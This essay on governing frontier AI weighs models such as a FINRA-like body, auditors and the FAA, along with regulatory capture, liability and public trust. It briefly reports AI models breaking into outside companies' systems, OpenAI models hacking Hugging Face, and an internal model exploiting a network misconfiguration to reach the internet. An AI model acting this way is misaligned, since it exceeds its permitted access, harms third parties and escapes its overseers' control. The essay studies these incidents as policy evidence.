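Good standards also depend on honest auditors. Enron, an American energy company that had hidden huge debts, collapsed in the same year that the accounting board became independent. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned more from Enron for consulting and other services than for the audit. In 2002 Congress moved oversight of auditors from the profession to a new board under the SEC. If AI followed this whole history, it would have a standard-setter, auditors and a public body to inspect the auditors.

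Evidence from high-hazard industries is more encouraging about voluntary initiatives. Simpson and colleagues examined aviation and nuclear power and concluded that such initiatives can play an important role in governing frontier AI, because they apply companies' own expertise and money to new risks. The researchers see this as a way to reduce danger without overburdening firms. But they chose two industries where they believe industry groups were key to safety, so their cases cannot show how often such groups fail.

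In both industries, a regulator could already shut down an operator, and the FAA exerts some pressure to adopt the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's voluntary measures. Voluntary initiatives seem most likely to help when companies have something to lose by refusing to take part. Steele (2026) draws a similar lesson from finance in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*. He thinks self-regulators there can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

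### Trump v. Slaughter and the president's control

Gadinis has a legal reason for keeping the standard-setter private. Congress used to protect the heads of some agencies from the president by giving them fixed terms and allowing their removal only for specified reasons. The Regulatory Review's *Presidential Supremacy Threatens Economic Stability* (2026) explains that this was meant to shield them from political pressure and favouritism. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, despite this protection, and she sued. The Supreme Court ruled for the president in Trump v. Slaughter in June 2026, overturning a 1935 precedent. It held that an agency that exercises executive power must answer to the president.

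According to Gadinis, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House, and an AI agency would too. A president could dismiss its head for blocking a favoured company's model, or for refusing to block a rival's. This fear is realistic for Anthropic, and not only because of the order in June. Wilf-Townsend describes how the Defense Secretary designated the company a supply-chain risk in February after it refused certain contract terms, and how a federal court then halted the designation.

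But the argument may be too broad, because it would also apply to the FAA. The FAA has belonged to a cabinet department since 1967, under a secretary whom the president can dismiss, and has still built a good record. Published standards, expert staff and the right to challenge decisions in court have given airlines and manufacturers considerable protection. AEI, a think tank that favours free markets, similarly argues that statutes, agency procedures and the courts still make abrupt political changes difficult after Slaughter. These protections would be weaker for AI at first, because an AI agency would begin without agreed standards or a long record of decisions.

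A body that reported to a Treasury official would be no freer, because presidents could dismiss Treasury secretaries at will long before Slaughter. The SEC would once have been a clearly better supervisor, but it has lost much of its advantage. In February 2025, an order described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) required even independent agencies to submit draft regulations to the White House for review. Several commissioners still vote on the SEC's decisions, which makes a quiet instruction from the president a little harder to carry out.

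A private body could provide some protection under either supervisor. Wilf-Townsend suggests that the government could control private auditors by occasionally reviewing their licences, with a formal process for ending them, instead of directing their daily work. The president could not then dismiss an auditor just by sending a letter. Independent auditors could also tell the public whether a government claim about a dangerous model was plausible, which outsiders could not easily judge in June.

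The courts also limit the power a private body can have. In November 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because the Constitution limits how far the government can delegate its powers to private organisations. An AI body with the power to keep a model off the market would probably need similar review by a federal official whom the president could dismiss, which would bring it closer to presidential control.

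In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, proposes avoiding this problem by separating two jobs. Accredited private testers would measure what a model can do, and elected or accountable officials would decide what to do about it. Congress, the states and the public could all use the same results. This would make it harder for an administration to hide a danger, but it would not force the administration to act on one. A reassuring result also would not have prevented the Commerce Department from acting against Anthropic in June.

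### Five problems with a FINRA for AI

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy for the Council on Foreign Relations, considers a body inspired by FINRA a reasonable idea but raises five problems that its designers would have to solve. Nguyen has worked on AI at the National Security Agency, and Tabassi at the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

Independence is the most familiar of these problems. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies took fees from the firms whose investments they rated, and gave many bad investments high ratings. FINRA's majority of outside governors helps, but those governors may acquire conflicts of interest over time. Nguyen and colleagues propose funding the safety standards entirely from outside the industry and using the companies' money for shared testing equipment, with public-interest institutions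 running the tests. Wilf-Townsend describes a study in the Indian state of Gujarat that suggests a simpler remedy. Auditors there systematically underreported pollution when factories chose and paid them. When researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a common pool and monitored them better, the reports became more accurate and pollution fell. Illinois will let each AI company choose its own auditor, but a legislature could apply the Gujarat method instead.

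An AI inspector would have to deal with national security, which FINRA never has. A test may reveal how to carry out a serious cyberattack, and a body with early access to every frontier model would be an obvious target for spies. Publishing too much would help attackers, but excessive secrecy would turn the body into an extension of the intelligence services. Nguyen and colleagues propose that a small group with security clearance pass on information about threats without writing the tests, and that the body publish ratings, give companies confidential findings and classify the dangerous details. The government has started on its part, with a June 2026 executive order telling agencies to set up classified tests of models' cyber abilities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Espionage is harder to deal with,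 but having testers work on the companies' own secure systems would at least avoid creating another copy of each model to steal.

Allied governments may not accept an American body that American companies pay for, and the public may not trust one that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allies and public-interest groups and protect funding for assessments of privacy and other rights. Shared technical work could also help. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes plans to work with companies on practices that could later inform formal standards. But Amodei's short list of risks protects against political abuse, and a power to block a model over its effect on jobs would remove that protection. The body could instead publish its findings on these wider subjects without the power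 to block a release over them.

Access and talent depend partly on money. Companies now grant access release by release, so Nguyen and colleagues would tie several years of funding to guaranteed access, including to models that a company uses only internally. The company could then not quietly withdraw the funding or the access. A legal right of access would be stronger, and the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of one among the gaps in British oversight. An industry-funded body could also pay testers much better than a government agency could. Karpf worries that well-paid evaluators would depend on the industry. A compulsory levy would not remove that risk, but it would reduce it, because no company could cut the pay of a tester it disliked. Nguyen and colleagues would add scholarships and conflict-of-interest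 rules, so that evaluation becomes a career instead of a step towards a job at a lab.

Measurement is the hardest problem. Models soon reach the top scores on existing tests, reports often leave out how uncertain the results are, and a system can change after it has passed. Nguyen and colleagues recommend certifying a company's processes and monitoring continuously instead of relying on a single test result, and stating openly that early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence. This is probably the best answer available, but it creates a difficulty for Hassabis's proposal to make the tests compulsory only once they have proved "effective and robust". The voluntary stage could last for years if the science stays unsettled, unless Congress sets an end date.

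## The case against a new AI regulator

Amodei and Hassabis disagree about who should inspect frontier models, but both want someone to have the power to keep a dangerous one off the market. Others oppose creating any new body with that power. They argue that aviation became safe because people flew, crashed and improved their aircraft over decades, that requiring approval before release would stop a young technology from developing, and that existing law already covers most of the harm AI can do. Most of them rely on some of these arguments more than others, and some accept more oversight than their opposition to a new regulator might suggest.

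### Whether approval freezes a young technology

The early history of flight gives the first argument some support. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, and an official in 1910 would not have known what proof of safety to require. The first federal safety law came in 1926, after builders had tried many designs without anyone's permission.

Aviation kept advancing after the government began approving aircraft. The Commerce Department issued its first type certificate in 1927, and the DC-3, the pressurised airliner and the passenger jet all came later. An industry also learns little from crashes unless somebody finds the cause and makes every operator act on it. In *Divided by Design*, an undergraduate history thesis, Woolard (2026) argues that separating the FAA from the NTSB created this kind of feedback and was necessary for lasting gains in safety. "Necessary" seems too strong, because deaths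 per passenger mile on American airlines had already fallen steeply between the 1930s and the 1950s. But federal officials were certifying aircraft and investigating crashes in those decades too, so nobody knows how much trial and error alone would have improved safety.

Blake Scholl, a prominent opponent of new regulation, has direct experience of a rule that held a technology back. His company, Boom Supersonic, is developing a supersonic airliner, and in 1973 the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over American land. The ban limited speed instead of noise, so a manufacturer would have gained nothing by keeping the sonic boom from reaching the ground. President Trump ordered the FAA to lift the ban in 2025. But the FAA also let Boom fly its uncertified test aircraft, which broke the sound barrier over California that January. An experimental certificate allows such flights without paying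 passengers, so manufacturers can discover a new design's failures before they endanger the public.

### Whether regulation stopped nuclear power

Scholl also says that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stopped the United States from building nuclear plants. If true, this would be a serious warning. People blame a regulator for an accident at a plant it approved, but hardly ever for plants that were never built, even if utilities burn coal instead and the smoke kills people. An AI regulator would have a similar incentive to refuse approval, and the victims of a medicine discovered five years late would be as hard to identify as the people killed by coal smoke.

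The timing seems to fit the argument that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) discouraged reactor construction. American reactor orders began to collapse at about the time the NRC started work in January 1975, before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Utilities had ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, but they ordered only 13 from 1975 to 1978 and then none for about three decades. They eventually cancelled every order they had made after 1973.

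But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over its rules and most of its staff from the Atomic Energy Commission, so its creation was a smaller change than it looks from the dates. Electricity demand had been growing by about 7% a year, but after the 1973 oil crisis it grew less than half as fast. Utilities were borrowing at high interest rates to build plants they no longer needed, and they cancelled coal plants as well as nuclear ones.

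The cost of building American nuclear reactors had also risen sharply before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, compared costs per kilowatt of capacity in 2010 dollars, excluding interest. Among American reactors finished before the accident, the cost rose from $600–900 for those begun in about 1967 to $1,800–2,500 for those begun in the early 1970s. Most reactors still under construction at the time of the accident cost $3,000–6,000. Regulation probably contributed to both increases, since safety and environmental requirements were already increasing in the early 1970s, and the accident led to expensive changes in half-built plants.

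Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) tried to separate the causes of rising costs in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design*. They found that "soft" costs, such as the supervision of workers, accounted for more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of this. At recent plants, labour productivity was up to 13 times lower than the industry had expected. Some of the supervision and rework existed to satisfy inspectors, but the results still make it hard to blame regulation for the whole cost increase.

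Other countries regulated nuclear power and kept building. France built more than 50 reactors in about 20 years, mostly by repeating a few designs for one state-owned utility. Lovering and colleagues found that costs rose much less in many countries than in the United States and fell in South Korea, though outsiders could not audit the Korean figures. But France's later reactor at Flamanville reached the grid in 2024, 12 years late and at about four times the original budget. Two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, which started up in 2023 and 2024, cost more than twice their estimate. The two projects had different regulators, but both suffered from poor management and a shortage of experienced builders.

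"Stopped" is therefore too strong. A better-supported claim is that a regulator can make a plant much more expensive by changing the requirements during construction, especially if every plant has a different design. AI companies would be less exposed to this problem because they build a model in months, so a new rule could apply from the next one. Their short development time would also make a slow approval process more harmful to them.

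### The theory of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that a regulator serves the firms it oversees more than the public. The best-known theory of it, which the economist George Stigler published in 1971, does not assume that officials are corrupt. As the blog post *Regulatory Capture* (2026) explains, a rule change may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a handful of companies. They can afford lobbyists and experts to pursue it, while a member of the public who would lose a few dollars has little reason to read the proposal.

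In *Regulatory capture*, Steven Sinofsky, who used to run Microsoft's Windows business, applies this idea to AI. He is suspicious when a market leader asks for regulation, because he thinks such a company believes it has a huge lead and expects the rules to make entry more expensive for everyone else. Econlib, a site that favours free markets, makes the same objection to Altman's proposal for an agency that would license the development of large models and require tests before release.

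Sinofsky also doubts that leading companies know where their technology is going. When AT&T agreed in 1982 to break up its telephone monopoly, it kept the long-distance business, which it considered the future, and paid little attention to mobile phones. In 1998 the US government wanted to remove the web browser from Windows but did not object to the built-in networking software, although customers had paid hundreds of dollars for such software a few years earlier. These cases support his point about prediction more than his point about regulatory capture, because AT&T helped write its settlement and still lost the mobile market.

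Aviation provides a better example of capture. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) argues that the airlines captured the Civil Aeronautics Board, which did not approve a single new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline) in 40 years. The board kept competitors out by controlling routes and fares. Congress abolished that control in 1978 but left the FAA's safety rules in place. New airlines entered the market, and flying continued to get safer. An AI agency that could decide how many developers the market needed would risk repeating the board's failure. A safety test open to any company's model would threaten competition less, provided small firms could afford it.

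Companies can also use their influence to prevent regulation. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation with distorted priorities. This fits Stigler's theory, because a few companies would gain a great deal from avoiding a strict rule. The theory is therefore a reason to distrust AI companies whether they ask for a regulator or oppose one. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) rejects Trump's view that AI needs no regulation, but also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

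### The Trump administration's objections

The Trump administration has warned that regulation could slow the AI industry and has accused AI companies of seeking regulatory capture. In a speech in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation might "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. He also suggested that companies asking for rules might want to crush future competitors. Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

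By August 2026 Sacks had left that post and was calling Amodei's proposed regulator "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval while China adopted no such constraints (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). He also considers AI "too powerful to centralize", so he would object even to a fast regulator.

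Sacks was responding to a post in which Amodei said that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Kahn agrees with Amodei and points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. This is a fair point about competition, but a restaurant, unlike an AI company, does not risk losing its market by opening three months late.

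The claim about China is weaker than it sounds. Since 2023 China has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register with the government before launch. The checks are largely political, so they are a poor model for safety testing. But they have not stopped Chinese companies from making the best open-weight models. A legal deadline could limit the queues. In May 2025 Trump himself ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months. An AI regulator would need to decide in weeks, which would be possible only with enough expert staff.

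The administration's conduct also complicates its case against a new regulator. In June 2026 it used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. Without a regulator, AI companies may therefore still face government control, but with fewer published rules.

### How far existing law reaches

Lorica (2026) takes a more moderate position in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*. He considers an AI catastrophe relatively unlikely and would, by default, use existing laws to govern AI applications in each industry. A bank that uses a model to decide on loans already has to obey lending law, and a company that puts AI into a medical device has to satisfy the medicines regulator. CSET's *Governing AI with Existing Authorities* found that the FAA's current powers generally let it govern AI in aircraft and air traffic control, but it also found gaps in areas such as software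 assurance and pilot licensing, and a need for more expertise.

The courts provide another check. Under product liability law, a manufacturer may have to pay for injuries from a defective product even if it was not careless. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue such claims against the maker of a chatbot over her son's suicide. A new EU directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software as a product.

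Negligence law can hold companies liable even when they follow the usual practice of their industry. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still held the owner responsible for lost cargo because a receiver cost so little compared with the cargo. A court could similarly use a voluntary AI safety standard to decide what a reasonable developer would have done, even if most developers ignored it.

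These laws reach many of the harms that voters complained about in November, including harm to children from chatbots. They are much less useful when a company uses a model only internally. Such a model has no customers and may not belong to any regulated industry. Kierans and colleagues warn that it can remain invisible to outside regulators. A company that the model hacks could sue or go to the police only if it knew about the hack, and none of the three companies that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed.

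Such problems can recur within months, as they did at OpenAI. After its models hacked Hugging Face in July, the company paused parts of its training for two weeks and introduced stricter test environments, Kahn reports. In September, another internal model used a network misconfiguration to gain limited internet access, according to Lorica. No customer was injured, so nobody had a reason to intervene under product liability law.

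Liability also gives too little protection against the largest disasters. A company cannot pay out more than its assets and insurance, so damage beyond that amount does not make a lawsuit a greater threat to it. Congress faced this problem with nuclear power in 1957 and capped operators' liability, but also required them to have a licence. Lorica doubts that insurers could price AI risks with so little historical data, and notes that courts would struggle to separate faults in a model from mistakes by the business using it.

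Liability can also be as hard on an industry as regulation. American manufacturers shipped nearly 18,000 light aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. They blamed lawsuits for much of the decline, although recession and a surplus of used aircraft contributed. In 1994 Congress barred most claims against manufacturers over light aircraft more than 18 years old.

Lorica supports new requirements for frontier companies to secure their training, report serious incidents involving internal models, and give independent evaluators meaningful access. He is more sceptical of banning recursive self-improvement, because nobody has defined it clearly enough to enforce a ban. His preference for existing law therefore applies mainly to the uses of AI, and is compatible with quite a lot of new oversight of the labs.

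Others want to go further. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, says that AI faces fewer safety rules than milk and wants global regulation with an emergency brake (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk*). The number of rules is a crude measure, but dairies must meet safety standards before they sell anything, whereas liability law mostly applies after an injury. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, compare applying old laws to new technologies with hasty software patches that make every later change harder. They call the result "regulatory debt", and the use of export controls against Anthropic in June fits their description. They want Congress to create a new expert agency.

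### Early rules and late rules

Much of this disagreement is about timing. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people and businesses depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. His examples included lead in petrol, which was hard to remove once oil companies and carmakers had designed their products around it.

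Sinofsky warns against acting too early. He asks whether a law should be based on a model's size, its training time or its data, and whom each choice would favour. He says he has no answer for people who expect AI to end society within ten years, but notes that even the worst case at the congressional hearings that week was 50 years away. That timeline is less reassuring now that models have broken into other companies' systems. Waiting also becomes riskier as hospitals and banks come to depend on frontier models, because a regulator that withdrew a model would then disrupt their work.

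Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan do not oppose regulation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), though readers could easily mistake them for opponents. Two of them wrote the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which likens AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on the technology's abilities. They reject both the belief that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and the wish to protect existing institutions from change.

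Kapoor and colleagues want serious institutional reform. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years, so they ask how regulators could make testing faster. They also call for much more work on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so controls on a few companies' releases could provide only part of the protection. This is a reason to build other defences as well, but it does not settle whether a regulator should exist.

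Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer choices they could easily correct, rather than wait for certainty. Staged regulation follows that advice. A legislature could begin by requiring incident reports and access for evaluators, which produce information without delaying releases. Later, it could make tests compulsory and give officials the power to block a model once the tests work or models reach a specified level of danger. The FAA takes a similar approach with experimental certificates, tightening requirements as more people are exposed to the risk.

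If regulation is introduced in stages, the later stages may never come, because the companies may by then be rich enough to block them. Congress could reduce this risk by enacting every stage at once, with dates on which the later ones take effect automatically. Rules can also remain in force after they stop being useful, as the supersonic ban did, and an expiry date would force legislators to reconsider them. A duty to report incidents is such a small burden that it could safely continue by default. Whether to set an expiry date matters much more for a power to block releases, which could lapse just when models became dangerous or, if permanent, remain long after better tests had made it unnecessary.

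## Does trust in regulators explain why aviation is quiet?

Trust in the FAA is one possible reason that people ignore the routine work of aviation safety. Supporters of a new AI regulator often expect it to calm the public as well as make AI safer, which assumes that trust is the main reason. But flying kills so few people that there may be little to notice. People may also react more to a hazard's qualities, such as how new and uncontrollable it seems, than to its record. Airlines also keep safety out of their advertising, while AI companies talk about the dangers of their own products. Several of these explanations could be partly true, but they predict different things.

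| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in regulators | Attention rises when trust in the regulator falls, even if accidents do not increase | People who distrust the FAA ignore its routine work as much as people who trust it |
| Low accident rate | Attention follows deaths | Heavy attention to a technology that has killed few people |
| Perception of hazards | New and uncontrollable technologies attract attention whatever their record | A new, frightening technology that the public ignores |
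| Airlines' silence about safety | Companies that talk about danger attract scrutiny | Companies that say nothing attract just as much |

Accident rates cannot fully explain why AI company governance gets more public attention than aviation safety regulation. AI has caused no disaster comparable to an airliner crash, yet AI companies' boards and safety policies are front-page news.

### Trust as a substitute for knowledge

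The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann argued in *Trust* (1968) that modern life is too complex for people to check everything they depend on. Trust lets them act as if some of the things that might go wrong won't. Airline passengers, for example, could not travel if they had to inspect every plane themselves.

Anthony Giddens argued in *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990) that people rely on expert systems, by which he meant bodies of technical knowledge and the professionals who apply them. He held that people judge a system largely by the representatives they meet. In the case of air travel, he thought the crew's calm manner probably reassured passengers as much as any safety statistics.

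Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich tested part of this theory in *Perception of Hazards* (2000). They asked 91 people to rate the risks and benefits of 25 technologies and activities, how much they knew about each, and how far they trusted the authorities responsible for it. For hazards that people knew little about, those who trusted the authorities more saw lower risks and greater benefits. For familiar hazards, the researchers found no significant relationship between trust and these ratings. Few passengers know anything about flight-control software, and few chatbot users know how the developer tested the product, so trust should influence how risky both technologies seem.

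But a correlation does not show that trust reduces fear, because someone who already dislikes a technology may distrust its regulator for that reason. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon's 2005 British study of genetically modified food found that this explanation fitted their results better than the idea that trust came first. Perceived risk is also different from attention, since a person can think flying is dangerous and never read about certification.

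### What polls show about trust

The best recent evidence on aviation comes from AP-NORC's *Most continue to view air travel as a safe mode of transportation* (2025), a poll of 1,112 American adults between 6 and 10 February 2025, shortly after the collision near Washington. As Fortune (2025) reported, 64% called plane travel "very safe" or "somewhat safe". 55% had "a great deal" or "a moderate amount" of confidence in federal agencies' ability to maintain air safety, down from 62% in January 2024.

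The poll's margin of error was 4.1 percentage points. If the 2024 poll had a similar margin, the margin for the change between the two polls would be about 5.8 points, so the seven-point fall is only just large enough to distinguish from chance. According to AP-NORC, the fall came from Democrats, whose confidence dropped from 73% under President Biden to 60% under President Trump. Their answers may therefore reflect their view of the president as much as of the FAA.

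The public had the most confidence in pilots and the least in the federal agencies. This fits Giddens's theory, because passengers see pilots but rarely meet an FAA inspector. The finding fits less well with the claim that aviation regulation gets little public attention because people trust the regulator. About 45% of adults did not express even moderate confidence in the agencies, but there is no sign that as many follow aircraft certification.

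Trust in the oversight of AI appears to be lower. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults, conducted in August 2024 and published in April 2025, 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. When Gallup asked 3,128 adults in April and May 2025 to choose between safety and speed, 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Many Americans therefore want government rules for AI even though they doubt that the government will regulate it well.

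Polls in 2026 suggest that opinion of AI has become more hostile. *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) reports a Gallup finding that nearly half of adults under 30 think AI does more harm than good, a sharp rise in a year. Trust in businesses' use of AI also fell after two years of gains. In a Quinnipiac poll, more than three-quarters of Americans said they trusted AI only rarely or sometimes, although more people were using it. The Quinnipiac question measures trust in the technology, which may depend more on whether a chatbot gives wrong answers than on who inspects its developer.

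The gap between aviation and AI fits the trust explanation, although the polls used different questions. The same gap would also appear if people were reacting to the accident record or to how strange AI seems, since either could affect trust.

### How much attention crashes get

Airliner crashes get heavy news coverage even though aviation is regulated. Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000) reports Arnold Barnett's 1990 comparison of how often different causes of death appeared on the front page of The New York Times. Air accidents received 60 times as much coverage as AIDS, 1,500 times as much as car hazards and 6,000 times as much as cancer. These ratios make sense only as coverage per death, because otherwise even one front-page story about cancer would imply 6,000 about air accidents.

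The crash of an Avianca airliner near New York was the most closely followed news story of January 1990, according to Pew Research Center's *Avianca Airlines Crash Tops Times Mirror News Interest Index* (1990). American editors ranked the crash of TWA Flight 800 as the biggest story of 1996 and that year's ValuJet crash in Florida as the fifth biggest. Brookings' *plane crashes and public policy* (2016) contrasts these crashes with delays and poor service, which got some attention but which airlines could often contain by promising to improve voluntarily.

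The decline in crashes may even have increased the attention each one gets. In 1973, 89 people died when an airliner hit a seawall at Boston's airport. The New York Times ran the story on the lower half of its front page, under an article about transit bonds, according to *Counting Up, Counting Down*, a post on the pilot's blog Ask the Pilot. The pilot thinks much smaller mishaps now attract more interest. One newspaper page is weak evidence of a trend, but the idea is plausible, since editors have less reason to lead with something that happens every month.

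A low accident rate can therefore explain both the long quiet periods between crashes and the heavy coverage a crash gets. Passengers also react quickly to crashes. In the two weeks after a DC-10 crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, in July 1989, ticket sales for DC-10 flights fell by 36%. The plane's FAA certification did not reassure the people who stayed away.

### Dread, unfamiliarity and nuclear power

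The psychologist Paul Slovic asked why people fear some technologies much more than their death tolls would suggest. He and his colleagues had people rate dozens of hazards on characteristics such as how new each was and whether those exposed could control it. The ratings tended to move together in two groups, which Slovic described in *Perception of Risk* (1987):

- **Dread** combines a feeling of having no control with the potential for a catastrophe, fatal consequences and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits.
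- **Unfamiliarity**, which Slovic called "unknown risk", is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science or slow to do harm.

Commercial aviation scored fairly high on dread but low on unfamiliarity, while nuclear reactor accidents scored high on both. In an earlier ranking of the risks of 30 activities and technologies, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, put nuclear power first and commercial aviation 17th. Risk experts put nuclear power 20th and commercial aviation 16th. The two groups, both small, nearly agreed about flying but differed widely about nuclear power.

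Slovic's hazards did not include today's AI, so its place among them can only be inferred. Frontier AI is probably closer to nuclear power than to flying, because people cannot see how a model reaches its decisions, the technology is new, and some of its developers warn of a catastrophe that nobody could control. Other uses of AI, such as spell checkers, would score low on both dimensions, and people who use chatbots every day may come to find them ordinary.

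Slovic also argued that people treat some accidents as signals of worse to come. A train crash that kills many people may have little effect beyond their families and friends, because everyone understands trains and expects an occasional crash. A small accident in an unfamiliar system can have far larger effects. His main example was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which killed nobody at the time but badly damaged the nuclear industry. His argument would explain why the AI security incidents of summer 2026 alarmed people even though they caused no reported deaths.

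Nuclear power is hard to reconcile with the idea that strict rules calm the public. The United States has licensed the construction and operation of reactors since the 1950s, yet nuclear power became one of the most feared technologies in the country. Slovic found that people want stricter regulation of the hazards they dread most, so fear can cause heavy regulation. If it does, strict rules and public alarm should occur together.

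A defender of the trust explanation could reply that Americans had rules for nuclear power but little reason to trust the people who enforced them. Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. France is a better test of trust. Slovic reported in 1993 that French people saw nuclear power as about as risky as Americans did, but had more trust in the experts and officials who ran it. France built its reactors and got most of its electricity from them. Trust may have led people to accept a technology they still feared, although France's centralised government also gave opponents fewer ways to stop a project.

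Fear of nuclear power has since declined in the United States. Gallup found that 62% of Americans favoured using nuclear energy for electricity in 2010, 44% in 2016 and 61% in March 2025. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had much the same powers throughout, so these swings are more likely due to changes in energy prices, concern about the climate and the time since the last serious accident than to changes in regulation.

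### Airlines' silence about safety

Airlines decided early that talking about safety frightened customers. According to Gioino, the historian Richard Popp found that by the 1930s American airlines had unwritten rules against showing mountains, large bodies of water, night flights or maintenance work in their advertisements, because any of these could make a reader think of a crash. Today passengers hear about safety mainly in the legally required briefing before take-off, which many airlines have turned into a comic film or a song.

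Pan Am broke this rule in the 1980s, when it advertised its security during a wave of threats against transatlantic flights. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. Gioino thinks Amodei is making a similar mistake by presenting Anthropic as the safe AI company, since this suggests that AI in general is unsafe. Amodei instead blames the public's hostility on the industry's failure so far to deliver enough of the benefits it has promised, such as cures for diseases.

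Anthropic's advertising of its own caution helps explain why *The MisAnthropic Statement* singled it out, but it explains attention to the rest of the industry less well. The public became interested in OpenAI's board in 2023 because of a boardroom dispute, and voters were angry about data centres largely because of electricity bills and plans to build the centres near their homes.

Airlines can also stay silent about safety more easily than AI companies can. An airline does not need to persuade passengers that its aircraft are safe if they assume somebody else has checked. A frontier AI company has no certificate to show its business customers, who may be liable for what a model does and will ask about its safety. California's law also requires the largest companies to publish their safety frameworks. Airlines may therefore be able to stay silent partly because they have a regulator, which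 would be one way that regulation keeps an industry out of the news.

Silence can also hide a problem from people who need to know about it. Before October 2018, most Boeing 737 MAX pilots did not know the plane had the software that would cause two 737 MAXs to crash.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. It fitted larger engines to a design from the 1960s and mounted them further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To make the MAX feel like earlier 737s, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. The similarity was commercially important because airlines would not have to pay to train their 737 pilots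 in a simulator.

Boeing first designed MCAS to act only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, and only if two different kinds of measurement triggered it. In 2016, after test flights, Boeing extended it to low speeds, let it move the tail about four times as far, and allowed a reading from just one sensor to trigger it. If the pilots corrected the movement but the sensor was still wrong, MCAS would act again a few seconds later.

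Boeing's safety analysis had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" failure, two classes below "catastrophic". That rating allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor, because the rules forbid single points of failure only where the result would be catastrophic. The rating assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within seconds. The NTSB reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption by moving the tail in a simulator, without the other warnings that a faulty sensor would set off and that the crews who later died faced all at once.

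The Boeing staff who made safety findings for the FAA did not correct the error. The US House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Several of the engineers authorised to act for the FAA knew this, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised engineers reported undue pressure.

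The FAA did not find the problem either. The FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to know were unaware of how much Boeing had expanded MCAS, and they agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual. Quartz reported soon after the second crash that the agency had raised no major objections during development and had approved the findings of Boeing's own engineers.

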